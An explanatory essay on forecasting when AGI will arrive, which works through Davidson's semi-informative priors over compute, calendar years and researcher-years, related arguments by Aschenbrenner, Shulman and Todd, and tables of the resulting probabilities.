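| Path | AGI 2027–2036, record still Grok 4's | AGI 2027–2036, three doublings already made | AGI 2027–2050, record still Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4.3% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
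| Middle | 7.0% | 5.3% | 11% |
| Fast | 9.4% | 7.7% | 13% |
| Calendar-year prior | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.1% |

For the middle path, the first figure is 12.1/(91 + 69 + 12.1). If three of the 12.1 doublings have already failed, they move from d to n, so the numerator drops to 9.1 and the denominator stays the same. Larger secret runs would therefore lower the forecast, provided that the record expected for 2036 stays the same. On the slow path, they would lower it to the level of the calendar-year prior.

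M matters about as much as the choice of path. The 7.0% probability becomes 8.9% with M at 55 and 4.6% with M at 182. Starting at brain debugging compute, with M at 91, raises the 7.0% to 10%.

The compute prior's probability of AGI also shrinks over time relative to the calendar-year prior's. On the middle path, it is 2.7 times as high by 2036 but only 1.8 times as high by 2050. Most of the difference comes early, with a 5.1% chance of AGI from 2027 to 2030. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, it takes about another sixteen years to accumulate the same chance again.

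### "This decade or bust"

Several forecasters have argued from this shape that AGI will come either soon or much later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on one decade, since every generation is tempted to think it lives at a special time. He changed his mind because he decided that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years it will take. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as the amount of computation.

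At the height of Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, compute rose by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. Aschenbrenner expected about 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the four years after GPT-4 and more than 10 in the 2020s. He argued that most of these gains can happen only once:

- Spending can grow from a million dollars per model to clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. After that, it can grow little faster than the economy, at about 2% a year.
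- Chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI and moved to less precise arithmetic. Once chips are fully specialised, this source of improvement runs out.
- Algorithms will improve more slowly once most of the available talent already works on AI. He considered this the least certain of his forecasts.

He concluded that AGI might be a long way off if the scale-up doesn't produce it within five to ten years. He thought the most likely year for its arrival should fall late in this decade.

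His count looks about right so far. On the middle path, training compute grows by 5.8 orders of magnitude between 2020 and the end of 2030. Algorithmic progress, which he puts at half an order of magnitude a year, adds another 5, for a total of nearly 11.

The compute prior supports his claim about the most likely year much better than it supports "or bust". With the $1 start, 59 doublings of raw compute had failed by 2020, and counting better algorithms would only add to them. Ten orders of magnitude are 33 doublings. Even if M were zero, the chance of AGI in the whole decade would be at most

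33/(59 + 33) = 36%

and with M at 91 it is 18%. Anyone who thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive in the 2020s must start the count late, use a different distribution or know something about AI systems that the isolated observer doesn't. Aschenbrenner has such evidence in mind, since the rest of his chapter extrapolates from what GPT-2 and GPT-4 could do. He admits that the error bars are large, that developers could run out of data and that the trends could break.

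The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* answers such extrapolations with the familiar point that what can't go on forever won't. This is a fair objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027, but not to his claim of "this decade or bust", which already assumes that the growth will end.

### A uniform prior over orders of magnitude

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Davidson on later work, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Citing data from Sevilla and colleagues, he said that training compute had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, perhaps 24, with a little over half of that growth before 2010, and that it had since grown about four times as fast. Counting doublings from the $1 start gives a similar result. 56% of the growth up to GPT-4 came before the end of 2010, and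 the pace afterwards was a little over three times as fast.

Shulman then set limits on how much compute AGI could need. Early AI programs used about as much as a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, and it would have been surprising if that were enough. At the high end, he found it implausible that researchers couldn't do better than brute-force evolution, which discards nearly everything an animal has learned by passing on only DNA and repeats the same harmful mutations countless times. In the 2000s, he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over amounts such as 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations, with less on AGI arriving in the next five or ten years because nothing then looked close to it.

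He thought the current scale-up would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in ten years or slightly more. A uniform prior over those orders of magnitude therefore puts half of the probability on that period, if people ever build AGI.

This is far above anything the compute prior gives, because under a uniform prior each failure raises the chance of AGI in the remaining doublings, whereas under the compute prior it lowers the chance for the next one. If R doublings remain before the uniform prior's upper limit, the chance of AGI within the next d is d/R, and each failure reduces R.

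Shulman's probability of one half depends heavily on the upper limit for how much compute AGI could need. On the middle path, compute grows about 5 orders of magnitude from GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ FLOP by 2036. That is half the distance to 10³⁵ FLOP, but only a third of the distance to 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. To get one half, a forecaster has to be confident that AGI needs at most a millionth of evolution's computation. Shulman gives reasons to think evolution was wasteful, but they don't establish how wasteful.

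### Todd's race between AI and its bottlenecks

Todd thinks AGI is more likely to arrive when the inputs to AI research, including compute and research staff, are growing fastest. He says people often assume instead that it is about equally likely in each of the next few five-year periods. He measures compute by the total available for AI rather than the largest training run, and that total is tripling each year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine learning papers doubles roughly every two years.

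Todd expects AI compute to keep growing at its recent pace until at least 2028 and then run into bottlenecks. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, which makes nearly all of them. Once that share doubles, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need machines that only ASML makes. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year instead of the recent three- to fivefold.

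He estimates that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grows more slowly. Counting compute doublings gives a range similar to his second estimate. Compute growing at 1.5x a year would take between five and eight years to match two years of growth at 3x to 5x a year.

Todd concludes that the yearly chance of getting AI that can contribute to AI research drops substantially if it doesn't arrive before 2028–2032. He very roughly puts 40% on AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% on a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% on everything else. He says these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

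Todd's own yearly chances fall less than the argument suggests. If his first scenario covers 2027 to 2029 and his second covers 2030 to 2035, his figures amount to about 16% a year and then 11%. That is a drop of about a third, compared with two-thirds for the compute prior on the middle path. His explanation is that AI may be so close to automating software work by 2029 that even slow growth would be enough to complete the automation in the early 2030s.

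His total probability for the period before 2036 is also about ten times what the compute prior gives. The two estimates cover slightly different events, since transformative AI needn't meet Davidson's definition of AGI. But most of the difference comes from evidence that the prior leaves out, such as the growing length of the tasks AI systems can complete and revenue that has more than tripled each year.

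One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the article, objected that the companies themselves weren't forecasting such straight lines. Anthropic expected $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027, and OpenAI expected $100–120 billion in 2029. Those forecasts now look too low. Anthropic had nearly reached its 2027 figure by the spring of 2026, and Todd puts total frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion by October.

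The objection Todd takes most seriously is that AI may remain bad at long, ill-defined projects. Developers can train a model on mathematics or coding because software can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. If AI doesn't get better at such projects, it will eventually run out of new tasks to automate. Revenue would then level off, followed by investment, and AGI would take much longer.

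Knowing how fast compute grows doesn't settle these questions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, which compiles the compute data. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation between the two, Barnett says that Erdil's timelines were the most conservative at the organisation and that his own may have been the most aggressive.

### How long a slowdown delays AGI

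The more doublings AGI requires, the more a slowdown delays it. Suppose AGI requires eight doublings of compute beyond Grok 4. At 2.2 doublings a year from July 2025, developers reach that level in early 2029, and on the middle path they reach it about a year and a half later. If AGI requires twenty doublings, they reach it in 2034 with constant growth, but not until about 2050 on the middle path.

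Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of software tasks. The slowdown delays systems that can do month-long tasks by four years if they have to succeed half the time, and by seven years if they have to succeed 80% of the time. The more reliable systems would arrive later even without the slowdown, so more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

Their model starts from the assumption that the length of task depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

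dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When training and experimental compute also grow together, each doubling of compute multiplies the length of task by a fixed factor. This closely resembles Davidson's assumption that each doubling of the largest run raises technology by a fixed percentage.

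Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating compute to task length explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive.

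The forecast also leaves out research labour. An appendix adds it as a second input to algorithmic progress, and a slowdown in compute then has its full effect only if labour growth slows too. AI systems could supply that labour, in which case the yearly chance of AGI might not fall in the 2030s at all.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this possibility. It follows capability from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress depends on research compute and on how capable the AI already is. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, but for the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the process as at the beginning. With compute doubling every six months, the first half of the process takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

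In this model, research continues even if compute stops growing. Freezing compute at the start would lengthen the 18 months to about 31, according to the model's equations, whereas in Davidson's equation it would stop progress completely. The tenfold speed-up was chosen rather than measured, and the model begins only once AI can automate coding. But OpenAI made progress with GPT-5 without a larger training run, so the compute prior probably overstates how much the yearly chance of AGI will fall when compute growth slows.

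People disagree about how much AI can speed up research before it reaches AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected to Shulman that a few exceptional researchers produce most breakthroughs, and that a project can only move as fast as its slowest part. On this view, AI that helps everyone except those researchers would hardly speed anything up. Shulman thought there was a lot of truth in this, but said AI could still do useful work on a scale that no company would hire people for, such as designing training material for other models. He agreed that stronger bottlenecks would delay more of the benefit until AI can do the whole job. In that case, AI couldn't make up for slower growth in compute during the years when doing so would matter most.

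## Whether every doubling deserves the same chance

With M at 91, the compute prior gives a 1.1% chance of AGI to the first doubling, in which a researcher in 1956 spends $2 on computing instead of $1. Before any failures, it gives the same 1.1% to any later doubling that developers get to try, including the step from one frontier model to another twice its size. After the 69 failed doublings up to Grok 4, the chance for the next one falls to 0.6%. The prior therefore implies that a second dollar's worth of computing in 1956 was nearly twice as likely to bring AGI as a doubling of Grok 4's training compute is now.

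A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide drew the objection from the history of technology. In hindsight, the earliest attempts at any invention had practically no chance, and later ones had little more, until the prerequisites existed and success became almost inevitable. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Someone replied that Thomas Edison found his filament by testing thousands of plant materials, so each test really was like a lottery ticket. The commenter answered that Edison came late in the process, after others had built bulbs that worked but cost too much or burned out. On this view, a constant chance per attempt describes only short periods of work like Edison's.

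The commenter uses "chance" to mean the chance an attempt really had, given facts that nobody knew at the time, while Davidson uses it to mean the degree of belief of an observer who can't tell where the threshold lies. Even if AGI becomes possible at one exact amount of compute, this observer still has to spread belief over many possible amounts. But the compute prior's spread is strange, because seen from 1956 it makes AGI three times as likely to arrive with the first doubling as with the seventieth, when the opposite would have been common sense at the time.

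Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the work before publication, wrote in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear at the start, so that a trusting reader can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, the key assumptions are scattered. The assumption that every doubling has the same chance of producing AGI is a fair example, since Davidson lists it among the framework's weaknesses but puts his main defence of it in the twelfth appendix.

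The first of his three replies is to start the count later, which removes the absurd early doublings but makes the chance jump from zero to its maximum at the starting point.

### AGI as several tasks

The second reply is to suppose that AGI requires several separate achievements, such as automating teaching, driving and consulting, or a number of distinct breakthroughs. Each task gets its own prior, and AGI arrives when the last one is finished. Davidson assumes that the tasks are independent, so that quick success at one says nothing about the difficulty of another. If each of k tasks is 50% likely within m years, the chance that all of them are done within n years is

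(n/(m + n))ᵏ

He ran this model with calendar years as trials. To compare different numbers of tasks fairly, he held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%, which is what a single task gives with a first-trial probability of 1/300. When there are more tasks, each one must then be easier. The last column of the table gives his results, and the other columns follow from the formula.

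| Tasks | First-year chance for each task | AGI by 2020, seen from 1956 | AGI by 2036, seen from 1956 | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 17.6% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 15.3% | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 42% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 6.9% |

AGI by 2036 becomes more likely when it requires a hundred achievements instead of one, because the total probability for the hundred years from 1956 is fixed at 25%. Making all hundred in the first few decades is very unlikely, so more of the 25% has to fall later, and 2021 to 2036 is late in that period.

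The same model works with doublings of compute. If the chance of AGI within the first 91 doublings stays at 50%, then on the low spending forecast the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, rises from 6.9% with one task to 8.1% with two and 9.6% with a hundred. With a hundred tasks, the first doubling has almost no chance of bringing AGI. The chance per doubling peaks at about 1% near the fortieth, which the record reached in the early 2010s, and has since fallen to 0.9%. This answers the half of the objection about the second dollar in 1956. The other half still applies, because each new doubling gets a lower chance than the one before, although the decline is now slow.

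Whether the chance rises or falls depends on what stays fixed. At a first-trial probability of 1/1000, Davidson finds that assuming a hundred tasks raises the chance by 2036 from 1.5% to 2.9% if the hundred-year total stays the same. If the five-hundred-year total stays the same instead, the formula gives 0.1%. He mentions this as one route to a very low forecast. It assumes that AGI has so many hard parts that a century of work would almost certainly not finish them. He thinks this view deserves some weight but not confidence.

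A bigger change comes from knowing that several tasks remain. The figures in the table assume only that at least one task was unfinished in 2020, so for all the observer knows, everything else was done. Suppose instead that both tasks in the two-task model were still unfinished. Each has a 16/(100 + 64 + 16) chance of completion by 2036, or 8.9%, and the chance of finishing both is 0.8% instead of 5.4%. Davidson gives a similar example in which each task follows Laplace's rule:

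| Tasks known to remain in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

These figures would be the same if researchers had started with a thousand tasks and already completed 997. If the tasks are assumed to be independent, those 997 successes are no evidence that the last three are manageable, though any sensible observer would take them as such. Davidson calls the assumption aggressive. It is especially doubtful when the trials are doublings of compute, because one larger training run can improve a system at many tasks at once. The isolated observer also can't know which tasks remain, so only a forecaster who has looked at actual AI systems could use these low figures.

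Requiring the tasks to happen in order strengthens the effect. Davidson had to simulate this sequential model, in which researchers can complete at most one step per trial. With ten steps and the same hundred-year total, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer, then overtakes the single-task model's after about fifty years. From then on, the two chances stay within a factor of two of each other. He rejects any sequence long enough to rule out AGI before 2020, because nobody in 1956 had grounds for that much confidence.

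An academic who reviewed the report thought the sequence deserved much more attention. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in a row, a forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. The chance of success can also change for reasons unrelated to research, for example if a government turns against AI or a country attacks a rival that seems close to AGI. The sequential model only partly addresses these concerns. It includes steps, but the observer never learns that anyone has completed one, and the chance of completing a given step changes only because failures make it look harder.

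### Judging only the resulting distribution

Davidson's third reply, in Appendix 12, is that nobody has to believe in the trials. They produce a probability distribution over the amount of time, research or compute that AGI requires, and a forecaster can judge this distribution directly. With v = 1, the probability that AGI arrives on exactly the nth trial is approximately

M/(M + n)²

This declines slowly at first, reaching a quarter of its starting value after M trials. If this shape is reasonable, it doesn't matter that it comes from an unrealistic story about repeated attempts. He expects that using another reasonable shape, while keeping the same views about the initial difficulty of AGI and how much weight past failures deserve, would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two.

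He tests this with two distributions that decline more slowly. In the first, each year has a known chance of success, so an observer learns nothing from failures. In the second, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, as judged from 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these give a 5.2% and 5.3% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2% for the faster-declining distribution. With 1/100, they give 15% and 16%, less than double the 8.9% it gives.

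The test goes differently with doublings of compute. Under the low spending forecast, the compute prior gives 6.9%. A known, constant chance with the same starting value gives 11%. An equal share for every doubling gives

11.1/(90.8 − 58.7) = 35%

which is five times the original figure. The shape mattered little for calendar years because only 64 had passed out of an M of 299. By 2020, compute had gone through 59 doublings out of 91, enough for the distributions to separate. The 35% does depend on a strong claim, however. If every doubling gets an equal share of 1/91, the shares run out after 91 doublings, so AGI is certain to arrive by about 10³³ FLOP. Davidson's defence therefore works for someone who knows of no such limit, and fails for someone who does.

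The same academic reviewer asked how anyone could tell whether a set of distributions was adequate, and objected to reducing the uncertainty to a single distribution. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but a decision-maker may want to treat them differently. The reviewer preferred to keep several weighted distributions and choose the action that minimises regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

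The report's author replied with an example in which investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, one puts AGI near and four put it far away. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But investing can cause a regret of at most 1, while not investing can cause a regret of 2, so a cautious person who minimises the largest possible regret does invest. He accepted that his results were only one perspective and likely to omit considerations nobody had thought of. To compare decision rules, he would have had to model what people could do about AGI and what each action was worth, which is a much larger project.

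### Why the method handles end-points badly

A long tail makes it hard to include any limit on how much AGI could require. Each failure lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds, so the probability that AGI has still not arrived falls more and more slowly. It halves after M trials, again after another 2M, and again after another 4M. At a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, AGI has a 20% chance of taking more than 1,200 years and a 3% chance of taking more than 10,000. With 0.5 virtual successes, these chances rise to 33% and 12%.

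This suits an observer with no idea how hard AGI might be, but not one who is fairly sure of an upper limit. Davidson gives the example of someone who knows that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is one trial, then 20/(M + 20) has to equal 0.9, so M is only 2.2. The chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP is then

3/(2.2 + 3) = 57%

and by 10²⁹ FLOP it is 80%. The forecaster said nothing about which part of the range was likelier, yet more than half the probability falls in the first three of its twenty orders of magnitude. Greater confidence in the upper limit makes the problem worse. At 95%, M falls to about 1, and the chance of AGI within the first order of magnitude alone rises from 31% to 49%.

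The updating goes wrong as well. Grok 4's training run is 6.7 orders of magnitude above this forecaster's starting point. The forecaster's prior gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by that level of compute, so updating on its absence raises the probability that AGI needs more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP from 10% to 40%. A run that covers a third of the range therefore sharply reduces the forecaster's confidence in the 10⁴⁰ limit, which is thirteen orders of magnitude further on. That makes no sense if the confidence came from a separate argument about, say, evolution.

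### Equal probability for each order of magnitude

Davidson recommends that a forecaster with an end-point use a log-uniform distribution, which, like Shulman's prior, is uniform over orders of magnitude. His example runs from brain debugging compute, 10²¹ FLOP, to Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP. He sets aside 20% for AGI needing more than that. The other 80% covers twenty orders of magnitude, so each gets 4%.

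GPT-3 had used up about 2.5 of these by 2020, which left 90% of the probability. The low spending forecast adds 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, and the chance of AGI is

(3.3 × 4%)/90% = 15%

The high forecast adds 6.3 orders and gives 28%. Davidson gives 29% in one table and 28% in another.

As with Shulman's prior, each doubling that fails to produce AGI raises the chance that the next one will. That chance starts at 1.2%, is 1.6% after Grok 4, and would be 2.7% at 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson thinks success should look less likely in the 501st year of a research effort, after 500 failures, than in the 51st, after 50. That can easily be wrong if we expect an end-point.

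The next table repeats the calculation, starting from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP and assuming that this is still the record at the end of 2026 and that AGI hasn't arrived by then. The middle column uses the evolutionary anchor, which has the same starting point as the log-uniform but gives AGI a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP instead of 80%.

| Path | Compute prior from $1, M = 91 | Compute prior from 10²¹ FLOP, M = 66 | Log-uniform |
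|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4.3% | 7.8% | 11% |
| Middle | 7.0% | 12% | 19% |
| Fast | 9.4% | 16% | 26% |

On the middle path, the growth in compute up to Grok 4 covers 5.7 orders of magnitude, which leaves 77% of the probability. The record then grows by another 3.6 orders of magnitude, each worth about 4%, for a total of 14.6%. The chance of AGI during that growth is therefore 14.6/77, or 19%. If developers have already made three of those doublings in unreported runs, the chance drops to 15%.

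Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from how confident each forecaster is that AGI will arrive by 10⁴¹ FLOP. If the log-uniform forecaster puts 50% on amounts above 10⁴¹ FLOP, as the evolutionary anchor does, the middle path gives 11%, slightly below the anchor's 12%. If the compute prior instead gives AGI an 80% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, M falls to 17 doublings and the middle path gives 25%, more than the log-uniform's 19%. But this version would have given AGI a 53% chance by Grok 4's level of compute, compared with 23% for the log-uniform, so its predictions have been much worse so far.

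The starting point matters less for the log-uniform prior. Spreading the 80% from $1 of compute in 1956 to 10⁴¹ FLOP adds fifteen orders of magnitude of failure, but lowers the middle path's estimate only from 19% to 16%. Those failures rule out low amounts of compute without changing the relative probabilities of higher amounts.

The weak point is the upper limit. Davidson warns that an arbitrary limit makes the chance per doubling arbitrary too. That chance also climbs to nearly 6% at the limit and then has to drop, because only the 20% remains and there is no rule for spreading it. A log-normal distribution, a bell curve over orders of magnitude, would avoid this abrupt change. Davidson thinks it could be reasonable for someone with an upper limit, but he didn't model it. It would also require the forecaster to say which amount of compute is most likely, and the isolated observer has no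 evidence about that.

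## The combined estimate and what moves it

Davidson applies the chain from calendar years, the two biological anchors and the log-uniform prior to both of his spending forecasts and averages the results.

| Model | AGI by 2036, low spending | AGI by 2036, high spending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from calendar years | 7.0% | 13% | 10% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | 18% |
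| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| All four | 11% | 20% | 15% |

His central estimate for the compute prior is 15%, almost four times the 4% from counting years. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the evolutionary anchor and the log-uniform prior, which both start the count late. The other two models average 11%. The estimate also gives half its weight to the low spending forecast, which has since proved wrong. Using only the high forecast gives 20%.

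### Where 22%, 25% and 28% come from

Davidson's range around the 15% estimate runs from 2% to 25% in some of his tables and from 2% to 22% in others. The chain gives 25% if we assume one virtual success, the high spending forecast, a doubling of research worth only one doubling of compute (X = 1), and a 1/100 chance of AGI in the first calendar year. He lowers this to 22% after considering half a virtual success, which makes past failures count for more. Confusingly, one of his footnotes gives 22% for the inputs that produce 25%.

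The same adjustment lowers his central figure from 15% to 13%, but his summary table lists the adjusted upper end, 22%, alongside the unadjusted 15%. Epoch AI's guide to the method gives the earlier figures of 2%, 15% and 25%.

The summary table also gives 28% for a high first-trial probability combined with a late start. This matches the log-uniform prior under the high spending forecast. Combining a late start with the high first-trial probability used to get the 25% would give about 60%, so the framework can produce estimates above 28%.

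### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. It starts from the chain's central inputs, which give 9.6% when the two spending forecasts have equal weight.

| Input | Change | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in the first calendar year | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 4.2% to 15% |
| Doublings of compute worth one doubling of research (X) | 10 to 1 | 6.2% to 17% |
| Spending on the largest run by 2036 | $100 million to $100 billion | 6.9% to 12% |
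| Start of the count | $1 in 1956 to 10²¹ FLOP | 9.6% to 14% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 6.9% to 9.6% |

The top two inputs affect the estimate most, both through M, and they also depend most on judgment. Spending has the third-largest effect, and the record since 2020 has already resolved some of the uncertainty about it.

The inputs also interact, because failures matter more when M is small. With X at 1, for example, halving the virtual successes cuts the chain's result under high spending from 22% to 13%.

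### Halving the virtual successes

Halving the virtual successes made little difference in the calendar-year prior. It doubles the weight of the failures in the denominator N + n/v, so at a first-trial probability of 1/300 the 64 failed years count as 128. The denominator rises from 364 to 428, and the chance of AGI in the next year falls by 15%.

For the lifetime anchor, the number of failed doublings (59) is about equal to M (60). Doubling the failures raises the denominator from about 119 to 178, which cuts the chance of AGI at the next doubling by a third. Davidson reports a smaller drop in the probability of AGI by 2036, from 12% to 9.2%. He probably also raised the first-trial probability enough to keep AGI 50% likely by a lifetime's compute, since the formula comes close to his figure with that adjustment.

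The estimate depends on how surprising the failures are, whatever the unit. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the report shows the same effect with calendar years. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first fifty years gives it a 12% chance of arriving by 2036 when using one virtual success, but 8.9% when using half of one.

Halving the virtual successes lowers the central compute estimate only from 15% to 14% when late starts keep half the weight. The log-uniform prior has no virtual successes, so it doesn't change. The evolutionary anchor's estimate rises slightly, from about 17% to 19%, if AGI stays 50% likely by evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP. With fewer virtual successes, more of that 50% falls on the first doublings after the start, and only eight of those had passed without producing AGI by 2020.

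### Taking weight from the priors that expected AGI sooner

An average with fixed weights leaves out part of the evidence. Some priors gave AGI a much higher chance of arriving by 2020 than others did, and those priors should lose weight because AGI had not arrived by then. Davidson at first thought this adjustment was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example about a button that may or may not make a sound.

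Alex gives equal weight to two theories: that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and that the button never makes one. He therefore gives the first press a 25% chance. If he keeps the weights fixed, he also gives 25% to the second press after one silence and to the third after two. The chance of at least one sound in three presses is then 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, but it can't exceed 50% if there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. To be consistent, he has to move weight toward the second theory after each silent press.

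For AGI, Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior's weight by the chance it gave to what happened, which is M/(M + n). Up to 2020, this is 91/(91 + 59) for the compute prior, or 61%, and 299/(299 + 64) for the calendar-year prior, or 82%. If the two start with equal weight, the compute prior's share becomes

61/(61 + 82) = 43%

and the calendar-year prior has the other 57%. Under the high spending forecast, this lowers their combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.4% to 7.8%.

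With X at 1, the compute prior gave only a 24% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, so its weight falls to 23%. The combined chance drops from 13% to 8.3%, hardly more than with X at 5. For a forecaster who is unsure about the compute prior, a very optimistic version of it therefore raises the combined chance very little, because if that version were right, AGI would probably have arrived already.

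Models with late starts avoid this penalty. The evolutionary anchor gave an 89% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, so it gains weight against the calendar-year prior. The same reweighting applies among the four compute models, but Davidson averages them without it. Including it would have raised the unrounded average from 15.5% to 16.5%.

The years since 2020 have changed the weights very little. If Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, the chance of no AGI by then is 57% under the compute prior and 81% under the calendar-year prior. If AGI hasn't arrived, weights that were equal in 1956 become 41% for the compute prior and 59% for the calendar-year prior. On the middle path for compute, the two priors together give a 4.4% chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036.

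### The chance that AGI is impossible

All these priors imply that AGI will arrive eventually if compute, research or time increases without limit. Davidson therefore gives some weight to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. Under this hypothesis every trial fails, so each observed failure raises its weight relative to every other hypothesis.

How much the probability that AGI is impossible rises depends on what else the forecaster believes. With X at 1, a 20% probability of impossibility in 1956 grows to 50% by 2020, and under high spending the chance of AGI by 2036 is 11% instead of 22%. In the calendar-year prior with the same 20%, a first-trial probability of 1/10 oddly gives AGI a lower chance by 2036 (5.9%) than 1/100 does (6.3%), because someone who expected quick success takes the failures as a sign that AGI can't be built. Davidson considers this a strong reason to keep the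 first-trial probability below 1/20.

His central estimate gives 10% weight to AGI being impossible. He thinks this weight should be fairly small, since human beings show that general intelligence can exist. He also uses the weight to stand in for the most pessimistic version of the model with a hundred tasks.

### From 15% to 8%

For his overall estimate, Davidson gives 30% each to the priors that count calendar years, researcher-years and compute. He divides the compute share unequally, leaves out the log-uniform prior, and assumes that spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion by 2036. The formula then gives:

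| Prior | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 7.9% |
| Compute, chain | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 7.3%, the figure in one of his footnotes. His table has 7.5%, and his headline result is about 8%. Compute accounts for just over half of the total, and the evolutionary anchor alone accounts for almost two-fifths.

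He gives the compute prior no weight in his low estimate of 1% and 40% weight in his high estimate of 18%, which also assumes $100 billion of spending and mostly late starts. Much of the range therefore depends on whether a forecaster accepts the compute prior. Halving the virtual successes throughout the central mix has a much smaller effect, lowering the estimate from 7.3% to 6.6%.

### Ruling out the near future

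Davidson warned that someone who looked at the AI systems of 2021 might rule out AGI before 2025 or so. He says that if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of the drop comes from losing five of the sixteen years in which AGI could arrive. The extra failures only slightly lower the chance per trial.

That condition has now been met, at least by his definition of AGI. Rerunning the whole mix from the end of 2026, with Grok 4 as the record and researcher-years still growing 11% a year, gives a 5.0% chance of AGI by 2036 on the middle path, 4.0% on the slow path and 5.9% on the fast path. The slow and fast paths end almost ten doublings apart, but their results differ by only about two percentage points because more than half of the weight is on priors that don't count compute.

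### From a prior to a forecast

Davidson treats these figures as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. In 2021 he thought the gap between AI systems and human abilities should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers and Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the compute AGI needs pointed to higher probabilities over the following decades. Economic history could support an adjustment in either direction. American income per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but some models of the world economy over much longer periods predict a sharp acceleration this century.

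Other forecasters have used Davidson's work in roughly this way. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, asked Epoch AI staff how likely each of five forecasting models was to be essentially right. Cotra's model got half of the total weight and Davidson's got 28%, the most for any outside-view model. One person gave Davidson's model 50% and another gave it 8%. The 28% covers his whole mix, in which compute has 30% of the initial weight, so the compute prior gets only about 8% of the total.

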